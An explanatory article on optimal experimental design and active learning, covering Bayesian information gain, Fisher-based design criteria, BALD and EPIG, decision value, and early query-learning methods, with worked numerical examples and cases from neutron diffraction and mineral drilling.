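# Active learning and optimal experiment selection: choosing which observations to make when measurement is costly

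## What choosing an experiment involves

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which observations to make when each one takes money, machine time or an expert's time, or puts a patient at risk. Machine learning has its own version, active learning, in which the observation is usually the correct answer for a training example. In both, the experimenter lists the possible experiments, scores each by how much they expect to learn from it, runs one with a high score, and uses the result to update the remaining scores. This sometimes takes a great deal of computing. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) write in *Optimal experimental design* that the field presumes many calculations with a model are worth doing beforehand, because they may take far fewer resources than the experiments or because something else prevents experimenting freely.

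Physicists use neutron diffraction to study how a material's magnetism changes with temperature. They fire neutrons at a sample and look at the pattern the neutrons scatter into. A magnetically ordered sample produces extra peaks, which disappear when it is warm enough for the order to break down. In an antiferromagnet, the temperature at which this happens is called the Néel temperature. Only a handful of facilities in the world have the instruments, and demand for time on them far exceeds supply. The usual way to find the transition is to measure at a long list of temperatures chosen beforehand, covering a wide range at close enough intervals not to miss it. Most of those measurements are at temperatures where the pattern changes little.

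McDannald, Frontzek and colleagues (2021), in *On-the-fly Autonomous Control of Neutron Diffraction via Physics-Informed Bayesian Active Learning*, let a program, ANDiE, pick the temperatures instead. On manganese oxide it finished in 16 temperature steps. By their estimate, a well-informed conventional schedule would need 74, with half-degree steps within 10 K of the expected transition, 2 K steps within 20 K, and 5 K steps elsewhere. They did not run that schedule, but for a second material, an iron telluride, they ran a conventional one afterwards. ANDiE needed 14 measurements, about a quarter as many as the conventional run, and put the transition at 68.58 K, against 69.44 K. They count this as agreement, and the gap is under a degree, the accuracy they wanted. It is also about five times the two stated uncertainties combined, so ANDiE's stated uncertainty may be somewhat too small.

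Drilling for ore poses the same problem, with costs that are easier to state. *Effective information gathering for ore estimation, evaluation and perspectives on adaptive sampling* (2026) puts them at 30 to 100 dollars a metre, plus 5 to 50 dollars for each sample analysed, even with automation. At those rates, a 300-metre hole costs 9,000 to 30,000 dollars before analysis.

### Once round the loop

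*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory as a machine that predicts, selects an experiment, carries it out, measures, learns, and then selects again. ANDiE does the same on a small scale.

Choosing an experiment starts with a model of what might be true. For ANDiE, the candidates are curves of magnetic intensity against temperature. The Weiss model, a standard physical formula, generates each curve from a few unknown numbers, including the Néel temperature. McDannald and colleagues gave each unknown a starting range based on physical limits and expert estimates. For a prospecting team, the candidates are shapes of buried rock. *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (Caers, 2025) gives an example of an electromagnetic survey that bodies of many different shapes, sizes and orientations reproduce equally well. Companies commonly compute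 just one of these bodies and plan their drilling around it. Caers, who has three decades of experience in the earth sciences, blames that habit for many of the holes that hit nothing. Caers also wants the starting set tested before anyone plans new data collection. If no candidate can reproduce the existing measurements, the set is wrong and the geologists have to revise it.

The next step is to score each candidate design, meaning any experiment that could be made, described by the settings under the experimenter's control. The formula that produces the score is called the acquisition function. ANDiE's considers temperatures in half-degree increments and, at each, divides the width of the model's confidence interval by the noise expected from a measurement there. Neutron counts get noisier as they get larger, so a rule that used only the width would concentrate measurements on the brightest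 part of the curve, where they would yield little information. The goal of the scoring can also change during a project. Caers proposes that a drilling campaign first separate the competing geological hypotheses, then determine the volume of the ore body, and only then its grade. At the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, a planning program took a similar approach, choosing holes one after another partly to determine how far the high-grade ore extended. Caers, whose group took part, reports that the method was much more efficient than drilling on a grid.

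The experiment chosen is often the one with the highest score. ANDiE instead moves up to the first temperature at which the ratio passes a threshold, called the Bravery factor. The higher the user sets this threshold, the larger the temperature steps. ANDiE may only warm the sample, never cool it, because in some materials the transition occurs at a different temperature on cooling, and going back would mean heating well past the transition and starting again. The experiments available at any step therefore depend on those already made, which is common in laboratories but easy to overlook in theory.

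The instrument then returns an outcome, and the program updates. ANDiE calculates the height of the magnetic peak, with its uncertainty, and refits the whole family of curves. After 14 steps on manganese oxide, it inferred that it had passed the transition. The curve is flat above that point, so every temperature there is equally useful to measure, and ANDiE took a couple of 10 K steps and met its stopping rule. Stopping is also one of the options in mineral prospecting, where Caers describes the choice as "what data should we acquire next, or do we walk away".

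The Weiss formula, which guided the choice of measurements, described manganese oxide poorly. When McDannald and colleagues compared three models on the finished data, the Weiss formula put the transition at about 128 K, while the best-fitting model, an Ising model, gave 120.8 K, in line with earlier work. A model can therefore be useful for choosing measurements even if it is too inaccurate for drawing conclusions from them.

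### Belief in numbers

A much smaller problem shows the arithmetic. A device is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and two tests are available. Whichever state the device is in, test A gives the right answer 90% of the time and test B 70% of the time.

The hypotheses are the competing statements about the world, here "the device is faulty" and "the device is sound". The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any test, here 0.5 for both. The likelihood is the probability of a particular outcome if a particular hypothesis is true. Test A reads "faulty" with probability 0.9 if the device is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. For test B, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Likelihoods make planning possible because they predict what each test would show before anyone runs it.

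Now run test A, and suppose it reads "faulty". Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after the outcome:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{reading}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.9$$

The numerator is the prior for "faulty" times its likelihood. The denominator adds up the same product over both hypotheses, which gives the probability, before the test, of a "faulty" reading. Here that probability was one half. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that an experiment is worth running only if its outcome is uncertain in this way, since nobody needs to run one whose result they can already predict exactly.

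The posterior equals the test's accuracy only because the prior was even. If the device had come from a batch in which one in a hundred is faulty, the same reading would put the probability of a fault at 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8%. The prior's effect on the result makes it worth debating, and also makes people distrust it. Caers finds that mineral explorers avoid priors as too subjective but readily assume a single true value, which is a much stronger assumption.

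To compare experiments, it helps to have one number for how uncertain a set of probabilities is. The standard choice is entropy, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of hypothesis $i$. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and certainty has none. For the device, entropy is 1 bit before the test. After test A reads "faulty" the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and entropy is 0.47 bits, so the reading has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

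Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether they favour the right answer. Test A is wrong one time in ten, and if it reads "faulty" for a sound device, entropy still falls to 0.47 bits even though the probabilities have moved towards the wrong answer. A single outcome can also raise entropy. In the batch with one fault in a hundred, the prior entropy is only 0.08 bits because any given device is almost certainly sound, and a "faulty" reading raises it to 0.41. That reading is still useful, because it removes confidence that is no longer warranted. Scores for experiments therefore usually average over all the outcomes a design might have, and the average fall in entropy is called the expected information gain, or EIG.

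### Where the candidates come from

The loop needs a set of candidate designs, and there are several ways to get one. In active learning, the outcome of a query is usually a label, which is the answer someone must supply for an example, such as what a recording says or whether a document is relevant. Labeling can be very slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking up speech sound by sound takes 400 times as long as the recording, so one minute of audio takes a trained linguist nearly seven hours. Settles groups the ways of asking for labels by where the query comes from.

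A learner can invent its queries, building whatever input would teach it most. This gives the widest choice, but it can go wrong when a person has to answer. In an early trial with handwritten characters, many of the generated images were hybrids of several characters, and human annotators could not recognize any symbol in them. This problem does not arise when an instrument makes the measurement. Ross King's first robot scientist made up its own combinations of yeast mutant and growth medium, and a laboratory robot then checked whether the yeast grew. Settles reports that this method spent a third as much on materials as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as running experiments at random. ANDiE also invents its queries, since it can choose any temperature above the current one.

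A learner can also filter a stream of examples that arrive one at a time from the real source, either requesting each example's label or discarding the example. It might request a label when a measure of informativeness passes a threshold, or choose at random, with a higher probability for more informative examples. A more principled rule requests a label only when two models that both fit every label so far would disagree about the new example. The queries make sense to a human annotator because they come from real data, and the learner needs little storage, which suits a small device. But it has to decide on each example without knowing what will come next.

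The learner can also pick from a pool, a fixed collection of unlabelled examples. It scores all of them (or a sample, if the pool is very large), requests a label for the one with the best score, retrains, and repeats. Settles found this by far the most common arrangement in applied work, because many organisations already have many unlabelled documents or images and a limited amount of money for annotators.

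### Fixed and adaptive plans

The 74-step neutron schedule is a fixed plan, with every measurement chosen before the first one starts. ANDiE's plan is adaptive, since each outcome helps decide the next design. In some problems, adaptive plans do no better than fixed ones.

Take a straight line with the same noise everywhere, where the aim is to estimate its slope. If the measurements sit at settings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated slope is

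$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

This formula doesn't include the outcomes, so they can't improve on the best plan, which puts half the measurements at each end of the allowed range. With ten measurements between 0 and 10, putting five at each end makes the sum 250, while spacing them evenly makes it about 102, so the variance is about 2.5 times smaller. However, measuring only at the ends can't reveal whether the line is really a curve. In magnetic transitions, by contrast, the informative temperatures cluster around the Néel temperature, which is unknown, so early outcomes help a lot in choosing where to measure next.

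Rainforth and colleagues judge that adaptive design is usually more effective than a fixed plan, because each decision draws on everything seen so far. A recent benchmark makes this advantage look less dependable. In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) ran current methods on eight simulated design problems, giving each method the same 12 hours of training on identical hardware. Most of the methods learn a policy, a rule that maps the history of designs and outcomes to the next design. A well-tuned fixed plan performed strongly on several of the problems. Kerrigan and colleagues take this as a sign that those problems do not distinguish well between strategies, which may be right, but feedback may also be worth little in a fair number of real problems. Waiting for feedback can also be too slow. A field trial gives one harvest a year, so planting one plot at a time to learn from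 each could take decades.

Much of the early theory was about fixed plans. In 1918 Kirstine Smith worked out where to place observations when fitting polynomial curves. Ronald Fisher set out randomisation, replication and blocking in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), and in the late 1950s Jack Kiefer gave the competing criteria for a good regression design the letter names they still have. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, instead used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to value an experiment by the knowledge it should bring. Huan and colleagues note that such criteria were still largely too demanding to compute fifty years ago. Machine learning researchers took up the problem around 1990, starting with Dana Angluin's work on queries that the learner constructs itself (1988). In the mid-1990s came methods for choosing which examples to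 label from a stream or a pool of text, and a statistical treatment by David Cohn, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan.

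## Scoring an experiment by its expected information

Lindley valued an experiment by the uncertainty it should remove. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the experimenter wants to learn, $\xi$ for the design and $y$ for its outcome. The information gain from one particular outcome is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior:

$$\mathrm{IG}(\xi, y) = H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]$$

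Nobody knows $y$ before running the experiment, but the model gives each possible outcome a probability, $p(y \mid \xi)$, and the experimenter can average the gains with those weights:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\big[\,H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\,\big]$$

For the device that is equally likely to be sound or faulty, test A removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty whichever result it gives, so that is its EIG. Test B leaves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which have an entropy of 0.881 bits, so its EIG is 0.119 bits. Test A's EIG is about four and a half times test B's, even though their accuracies, 90% and 70%, are much closer.

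In the batch with one fault in a hundred, test A is much less informative. A "faulty" reading raises the entropy from 0.081 bits to 0.414 but has a probability of only 0.108, and a "sound" reading lowers the entropy to 0.013. The expected entropy after the test is 0.056 bits, so the EIG is 0.025 bits, about a twentieth of what the same test yields on an even prior. The EIG is never negative, and it is zero only when the outcome is statistically independent of $\theta$.

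### The same quantity from the other side

Bayes' rule, rearranged, equates two ratios:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)} = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}$$

On the left is the factor by which the outcome changes the probability of the hypothesis, and on the right the factor by which the hypothesis changes the probability of the outcome. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over all pairs of hypothesis and outcome, weighted by how probable each pair is. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$, so each side becomes a difference of entropies:

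$$H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)} H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)] \;=\; H[p(y \mid \xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)} H[p(y \mid \theta, \xi)]$$

The left side is the EIG as defined above. The right side is how much knowing the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Before test A, the two possible readings are equally likely, so the reading's entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the device's state would still leave 0.469 bits, because the test errs one time in ten. The difference is again 0.531 bits. This quantity is the mutual information between $\theta$ and $y$. It is symmetric, meaning that the outcome and the hypothesis carry equal information about each other.

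The second form is often much easier to compute. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and the entropy of a distribution over them is intractable to calculate directly, whereas the entropy of a yes-or-no label is simple to calculate. When the outcome is a continuous measurement, even the second form becomes hard to compute, since $p(y \mid \xi)$ is an average over all the hypotheses. The second form also shows why an uncertain outcome is not enough to make an experiment worth running. A broken test that reads "faulty" half the time whatever the device's state has an outcome entropy of 1 bit, but the second term is also 1 bit, so its EIG is zero. Choosing the design with the least predictable outcome, called maximum entropy sampling, is therefore safe only if the noise is the same for every design.

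ANDiE's neutron measurements don't meet that condition, so its score divides by the expected noise. If the uncertainty in the model's prediction and the measurement noise are both bell-shaped, with standard deviations $s$ and $\sigma$, the EIG of a measurement is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + s^2/\sigma^2)$ bits. The EIG rises with $s/\sigma$, so ANDiE's ratio ranks the candidate temperatures in the same order as the EIG would.

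One reason to use logarithms rather than another measure of spread comes from scoring forecasts. Suppose someone must state a probability that the device is faulty, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. If they test with A first, the probability they give to the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in nine cases out of ten, a gain of 0.848 bits, and falls to 0.1 in the tenth, a loss of 2.322 bits. The average gain is 0.531 bits. Huan and colleagues trace this justification to José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that a score for a reported distribution should reward honesty and depend only on the probability given to what turned out to be true. Those two requirements lead to the logarithm. They are reasonable, but people can reject them, and Ginebra (2007) observed in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that there seemed to be no universal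 agreement on what counts as a valid measure of information.

### Criteria for fitting a line

Statisticians who fit curves have another family of scores, based on how precisely the data would determine the curve's coefficients. Take a straight line, $y = a + bx$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, measured at settings $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The Fisher information matrix for the two unknowns is

$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} n & \sum x_i \\ \sum x_i & \sum x_i^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

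The inverse of $F$ has the variances of the least-squares estimates of $a$ and $b$ on its diagonal and their covariance off the diagonal. Matrices have no single natural ordering, so each criterion reduces the inverse to one number. D-optimality minimises the determinant of the inverse, which makes the joint confidence region for $a$ and $b$ as small as possible. A-optimality minimises the sum of the diagonal entries, and so the average variance of the estimates. I-optimality minimises the variance of the fitted line's predictions, averaged over a range of settings.

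With $\bar{x}$ for the average setting, $S = \sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2$ for the spread, and a range from 0 to 10, the three quantities are

$$D: \frac{\sigma^4}{nS} \qquad A: \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\bar{x}^2 + 1}{S}\right) \qquad I: \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{8.33 + (\bar{x} - 5)^2}{S}\right)$$

All three shrink as $S$ grows, and for any given average setting $S$ is largest when the measurements sit at the two ends. Noise in any one measurement tilts the line less when the measurements are far apart. With ten measurements, the D- and I-optimal designs both put five at each end. The average variance of a prediction is then $0.133\sigma^2$, against $0.182\sigma^2$ with even spacing. *On optimal designs for non-regular models* (2018) proves that the same half-and-half design is optimal for straight lines with certain kinds of noise that fall outside the standard Fisher theory.

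A-optimality also uses only the ends, but it puts nine measurements at 0 and one at 10. The intercept $a$ is the height of the line at $x = 0$. Its variance is the larger part of the sum, and measuring at 0 is the best way to reduce it. If $x$ is instead measured from the middle of the range, so that it runs from −5 to 5, the intercept becomes the height in the middle and A-optimality puts five measurements at each end, even though only the labelling of the axis has changed. Rainforth and colleagues criticise the Fisher criteria as a group for this sort of dependence, though D-optimality is unaffected by linear changes like this one. The EIG is unaffected by any one-to-one relabelling of the unknowns.

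For curves, the criteria disagree more often. To fit a parabola over a range, a D-optimal design divides the measurements equally between the two ends and the middle, according to the formula in *Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression in One Variable*. The documentation for the statistics program JMP includes a two-factor example, *Comparison of a D-Optimal and an I-Optimal Response Surface Design*. In that example, the relative prediction variance at the centre of the region is 0.536 for the D-optimal design and 0.208 for the I-optimal one, so confidence intervals there are about 60% wider under the D-optimal design. That may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but probably not for making predictions.

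### When the best design depends on the answer

The matrix for a straight line depends on the settings and the noise but not on $a$ or $b$, so an experimenter can work out the best design before taking a measurement. This is no longer true when the outcome depends nonlinearly on the unknowns.

Suppose a signal starts at a known level of 1 and decays as $e^{-\theta x}$, where $x$ is time and $\theta$ is the unknown rate. One measurement at time $x$ has a Fisher information of $x^2 e^{-2\theta x}/\sigma^2$. This is zero at the start, because the signal is 1 whatever the rate, and close to zero much later, because the signal has almost vanished. It peaks at $x = 1/\theta$, so the best time to measure is the signal's lifetime, which is unknown. If the experimenter measures at the guessed lifetime and the true lifetime is half that, the measurement provides 54% of the possible information. If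 the true lifetime is a quarter of the guess, it provides 4%.

In 1953, Herman Chernoff proposed guessing the unknowns and optimising the experiment as if the guess were right. Statisticians call the result a locally optimal design. This approach is sensible when earlier data make a good guess possible. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of mid-stage clinical trials that measure response at several doses, where the first phase has provided some information. The paper also reports that, in earlier work on dose-response curves, these designs tolerated wrong parameter values moderately well but were highly sensitive to a wrong choice of curve.

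More careful approaches are to measure a little, re-estimate and redesign, to choose the design that does best in the worst case, or to average the criterion over a prior. Rainforth and colleagues point out that averaging over a prior already requires a prior and a likelihood, which together amount to a Bayesian model. The experimenter may as well then use the EIG, which averages over the unknowns from the start and takes account of the whole posterior instead of the curvature around a single guess. The two traditions agree when the model is linear and the prior and noise are Gaussian. The design with the highest EIG is then the D-optimal one, with the prior counted as if it were extra data.

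The Bayesian reply also has a weakness, because the EIG depends entirely on the model's predictions about data that don't exist yet. Suppose test A is right only 70% of the time but its user believes it is right 90% of the time. The calculated EIG is still 0.531 bits. By the logarithmic score, however, the user gains 0.848 bits in 70% of cases and loses 2.322 bits in the other 30%, an average loss of 0.10 bits, and would have done better not to test at all. Rainforth and colleagues consider this dependence on the model arguably unavoidable, and accept that a heuristic may be the better choice when nobody can build an accurate model.

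### Information about what?

So far $\theta$ has been whatever the experimenter wants to learn. In practice people often set it to the model's parameters, because the model already defines them, even when they want to learn something else. Huan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated plume of a substance spreading and drifting across a square, where the design is the position of a single sensor. The best positions for locating the source are roughly a fifth of the square's width from the square's centre. If the aim is instead to predict the concentration at a particular place at a later time, the best position is quite different and depends on that place.

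Active learning has mostly scored inputs by their expected information about the model's parameters. This score is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) because, in its second form, it favours inputs where plausible versions of the model make confident but contradictory predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that this approach can go badly wrong. Its example uses a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that represents an unknown function by assuming that its values at nearby inputs are correlated. The correlation between the values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2}$, and the noise is as large as the prior uncertainty. The aim is to predict the function between 0 and 1.

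Suppose we take ten measurements, at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. By the formula for bell-shaped uncertainty, each yields $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+1) = 0.5$ bits about the function. The measurements are too far apart for their information to overlap, so the total is 5 bits. But the nearest measurement is 9 units from the region of interest, so its correlation with the function there is at most $e^{-81}$, and the predictions hardly change. With $M$ measurements at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$, the information about the function grows without limit as $M$ increases, while the information about the predictions goes to zero.

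The remedy is to change the target. Let $x_*$ be an input drawn at random from those on which the model will have to make predictions, and $y_*$ its unknown label. The expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, of labelling a candidate $x$ is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y \mid x)}\big[\,H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\,\big]$$

This is an ordinary EIG, with the future label in place of the parameters. It relates to BALD roughly as I-optimality relates to D-optimality. David MacKay proposed a version of it in 1992 for a fixed set of inputs, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) took it up again under the name EPIG.

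In Bickford Smith and colleagues' simplest experiment, a learner chose 50 points to label from a pool of 100,000 in two dimensions. BALD chose points at the extremes and did much worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. Enlarging the pool made BALD worse, because a larger pool contains more extreme points. On images of handwritten digits, EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in all three versions of the task. Its lead over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and the pool was full of other digits. EPIG kept most of its advantage when the learner had no separate sample of the inputs it needed to predict and treated the pool as representative of them.

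These were all classification problems on small, standard datasets, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is an open question. EPIG also takes more computation than BALD in classification, and it can be too narrow. A Gaussian process has settings, such as how quickly correlation falls with distance, that have to be estimated from the same data. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG, as normally applied to these models, gives a measurement no credit for improving those estimates.

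The principle extends easily to other targets. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) applies it to estimating how the effect of a treatment varies between individuals. *When, Where, How* (2026) uses it with pretrained models that predict a column of a table from labelled rows in their input. Updating such a model only requires adding a row to its input, so a program can try each possible label for a candidate and measure how much the predictions for other rows change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change them.

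### Information and decisions

Lindley's stated aim was to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach decisions. Someone who does have a decision to make may care about a different quantity. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, compared the best action before an experiment with the best action after it. If an outcome leaves the choice unchanged, its value is zero, however surprising it was. If the choice changes, the value is the improvement in expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each result would be. Averaging over outcomes gives the expected value of sample information:

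$$\mathrm{EVSI}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}\,u(a, \theta)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\,u(a, \theta)$$

Here $a$ ranges over the available actions. Subtracting the experiment's cost gives its net gain. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that patients cured or hours of research may serve as the unit instead of money.

Suppose the device's owner can withdraw it from service or leave it alone. Withdrawing a faulty device gains 1 unit, withdrawing a sound one loses 19, and leaving it alone gains nothing. Withdrawal is therefore worthwhile only if the owner is more than 95% sure of a fault. The owner leaves the device alone at the even prior, and still does so after one run of test A, which moves the probability of a fault to 90% or 10%. The run yields 0.531 bits but has no decision value because neither result changes what the owner does.

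A second run changes this if the errors of the two runs are independent. Two "faulty" readings, which occur with probability 0.41, raise the probability of a fault to 98.8% and make withdrawal worthwhile. The owner's prior also matters. If it is 94%, a single "faulty" reading from the weak test B is enough to make withdrawal worthwhile.

| Prior probability of a fault | Experiment | EIG (bits) | Value for the decision (units) |
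|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Test A once | 0.531 | 0 |
| 50% | Test A twice | 0.742 | 0.31 |
| 94% | Test B once | 0.027 | 0.32 |

The second run of A adds 0.211 bits, less than half of what the first run provides, but the first run is no use to the owner without it. Test B, near the threshold, is as useful to the owner as two runs of A, though it provides about a twenty-seventh of the information. In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, made the general objection that a theory based only on probabilities, without consequences, can't measure how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to act.

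The objection is valid, but meeting it requires a table of gains and losses, which many experimenters can't supply. ANDiE's users wanted a transition temperature that other physicists could use for purposes nobody had listed, and they had no such table to put into the formula. The EIG doesn't need one. The value calculation can also mislead an experimenter who looks only one run ahead, as it would if the owner rejected the first run of test A because its value is zero.

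Some comparisons between experiments don't depend on the stakes. If someone flips test A's reading at random one time in four, the result is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, exactly like test B. Anyone with A can therefore imitate B, so at the same price A is at least as good for every prior and every decision. David Blackwell worked out this way of comparing experiments in the early 1950s, and Lindley contrasted it with his own. Most pairs of real experiments can't be ordered this way because each is better than the other for some question, so their ranking depends on how the answer will be used.

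## Active learning: a learner that picks its training examples

A learner that has to make predictions uses its data to make as few errors as possible on later inputs. Machine learning researchers took some years to turn that aim into a criterion for choosing examples. They started with a simpler problem, in which a learner asks a teacher questions to identify an unknown rule exactly.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question a learner can ask. In one example, the unknown rule determines which of two poker hands wins. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one hand beats another, and the teacher answers yes or no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and if it is wrong, the teacher replies with a pair of hands that the rule gets wrong.

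Equivalence queries can be very efficient. Suppose 1,024 rules are possible, and the learner always proposes the answer that most of them give in each case. If the teacher returns a counterexample, at least half the rules were wrong about it, and the learner discards them. Ten rounds are enough, whereas proposing the rules one at a time could take 1,023. Membership queries are sometimes no better than exhaustive search. If the rule picks out a single string of ten binary digits, each unsuccessful query eliminates only one string, so the learner could need 1,023 queries.

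Both kinds of question are hard to put to a human. Angluin thought it unreasonable to expect an expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested testing the proposed rule on random examples instead. Membership queries have the same problem as the invented handwritten characters. With X-rays of possible tumours, for instance, it may be hard to simulate an image with only the features the learner wants to ask about.

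### Asking only where the answer is open

In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), Cohn, Atlas and Ladner instead filtered a stream of real examples. Suppose the unknown concept is an upright rectangle in the plane, and each label says whether a point is inside it. Any point within the smallest upright rectangle around the known inside points must also be inside, so its label is redundant. The known outside points similarly determine the labels in other parts of the plane. The remaining points, which some rectangles that fit every known label contain and others don't, make up what they call the region of uncertainty. Their method, selective sampling, requests labels only for examples in this region.

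The advantage grows as learning shrinks the region. If the region contains 5% of the examples, 19 in 20 random labels give the learner no new information, while every label inside the region rules out some rectangles. Any rectangle that fits the data has an error rate no higher than the region's share of the examples.

For neural networks, nobody can compute the region exactly. One shortcut is to train a single network and query inputs where its output lies between a clear yes and a clear no, but this can miss part of the concept. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner tried it with outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, on a concept made of two separate triangles. In one run, the first random sample included no point from the right-hand triangle. The network then gave confidently negative outputs for everything on that side, so the queries were concentrated on the left, and after ten rounds they still had not found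 the second triangle. The method measured the uncertainty of only one set of weights, although many others would have fitted the same data.

They therefore trained two networks on the same labels. The first also trained on random background points marked as negative, with a weight too small to override the real labels, so that it kept the region it classified as positive as small as possible. The second also trained on background points, but marked as positive. The learner then requested labels for inputs on which the two networks disagreed.

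On a simulated problem with 25 inputs, the selective learner's error fell almost exponentially with the number of labels. Based on the fitted curves, its error was about 4% after 150 labels, compared with 13% for networks trained on random examples. The gain was much smaller on a more realistic task, predicting whether an electrical power system is secure under given loads. Training on 500 random examples and 2,000 chosen in a single round gave an error of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random examples.

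Cohn, Atlas and Ladner saw that a flexible model would weaken the method. If versions of the model that fit the data disagree about nearly every input, the region covers nearly everything until the learner hardly needs help. The method also makes no distinction between an input that only a few odd versions dispute and one that splits the versions evenly. Giving each version a probability fixes this second problem. MacKay (1992) did so for neural networks in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, and derived separate scores for learning about the model's parameters, its predictions in a region of interest, and which of two models is right. All three scores assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness.

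### Choosing the input that leaves the least variance

Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, started from prediction error itself. Let $y$ be the outcome at some input $x$, and $\hat y$ the learner's prediction there. The expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mathbb{E}[y])^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y] - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - \mathbb{E}[\hat y])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

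The noise is the scatter in the outcomes, which no choice of training data can reduce. The bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over many possible training sets, such as the error of a straight line fitted to a curve. The variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan assumed that the squared bias was negligible compared with the total error, so they aimed to reduce the variance.

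Their learner chooses each new input in four steps:

1. Draw a set of reference inputs at random from those on which the learner will have to make predictions.
2. For each candidate input $\tilde x$, use the current model to predict the distribution of its outcome.
3. Calculate the variance that the prediction at each reference input would have, on average over that distribution, if the candidate joined the training set.
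4. Average over the reference inputs, and ask for the outcome of the candidate with the lowest result.

An earlier conference version of the paper gives MacKay's formula for the third step. Write $v(x)$ for the present variance of the prediction at $x$, $c(x, \tilde x)$ for the covariance between the predictions at the two inputs, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise. Then

$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = v(x) - \frac{c(x, \tilde x)^2}{\sigma^2 + v(\tilde x)}$$

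A measurement improves the prediction at $x$ more when it is strongly correlated with that prediction, and less when it is noisy. The formula is exact for a straight line. In the earlier example with ten evenly spaced measurements, an eleventh in the middle would reduce the average prediction variance from $0.182\sigma^2$ to $0.173\sigma^2$. An eleventh at either end would reduce it to $0.159\sigma^2$, so the learner picks an end. This is I-optimality applied one measurement at a time.

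For a neural network the formula is only approximate, because it treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their current values and assumes normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. It also takes a lot of computation, since each new example requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight and then retraining the network. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan therefore turned to two models for which they could calculate the expected variance directly.

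A mixture of Gaussians describes inputs and outcomes together as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A standard procedure, the EM algorithm, fits them by alternately sharing out the examples among the clouds and refitting each cloud to its share. Within cloud $i$, the prediction is a straight line through the centre, with variance

$$v_i(x) = \frac{s_i^2}{n_i}\left(1 + \frac{(x - \mu_i)^2}{\tau_i^2}\right)$$

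Here $n_i$ is the number of examples the cloud accounts for, which may be fractional, $s_i^2$ is the scatter of outcomes around its line, and $\mu_i$ and $\tau_i^2$ are the mean and variance of its inputs. The variance of the whole prediction is $\sum_i h_i(x)^2\, v_i(x)$, where $h_i(x)$ is the probability that cloud $i$ is responsible for input $x$. To evaluate a candidate $\tilde x$, the program raises each $n_i$ by $h_i(\tilde x)$, computes the expected change in $s_i^2$ with an exact formula, and recomputes the sum. It refits the mixture only after choosing a candidate and observing its outcome.

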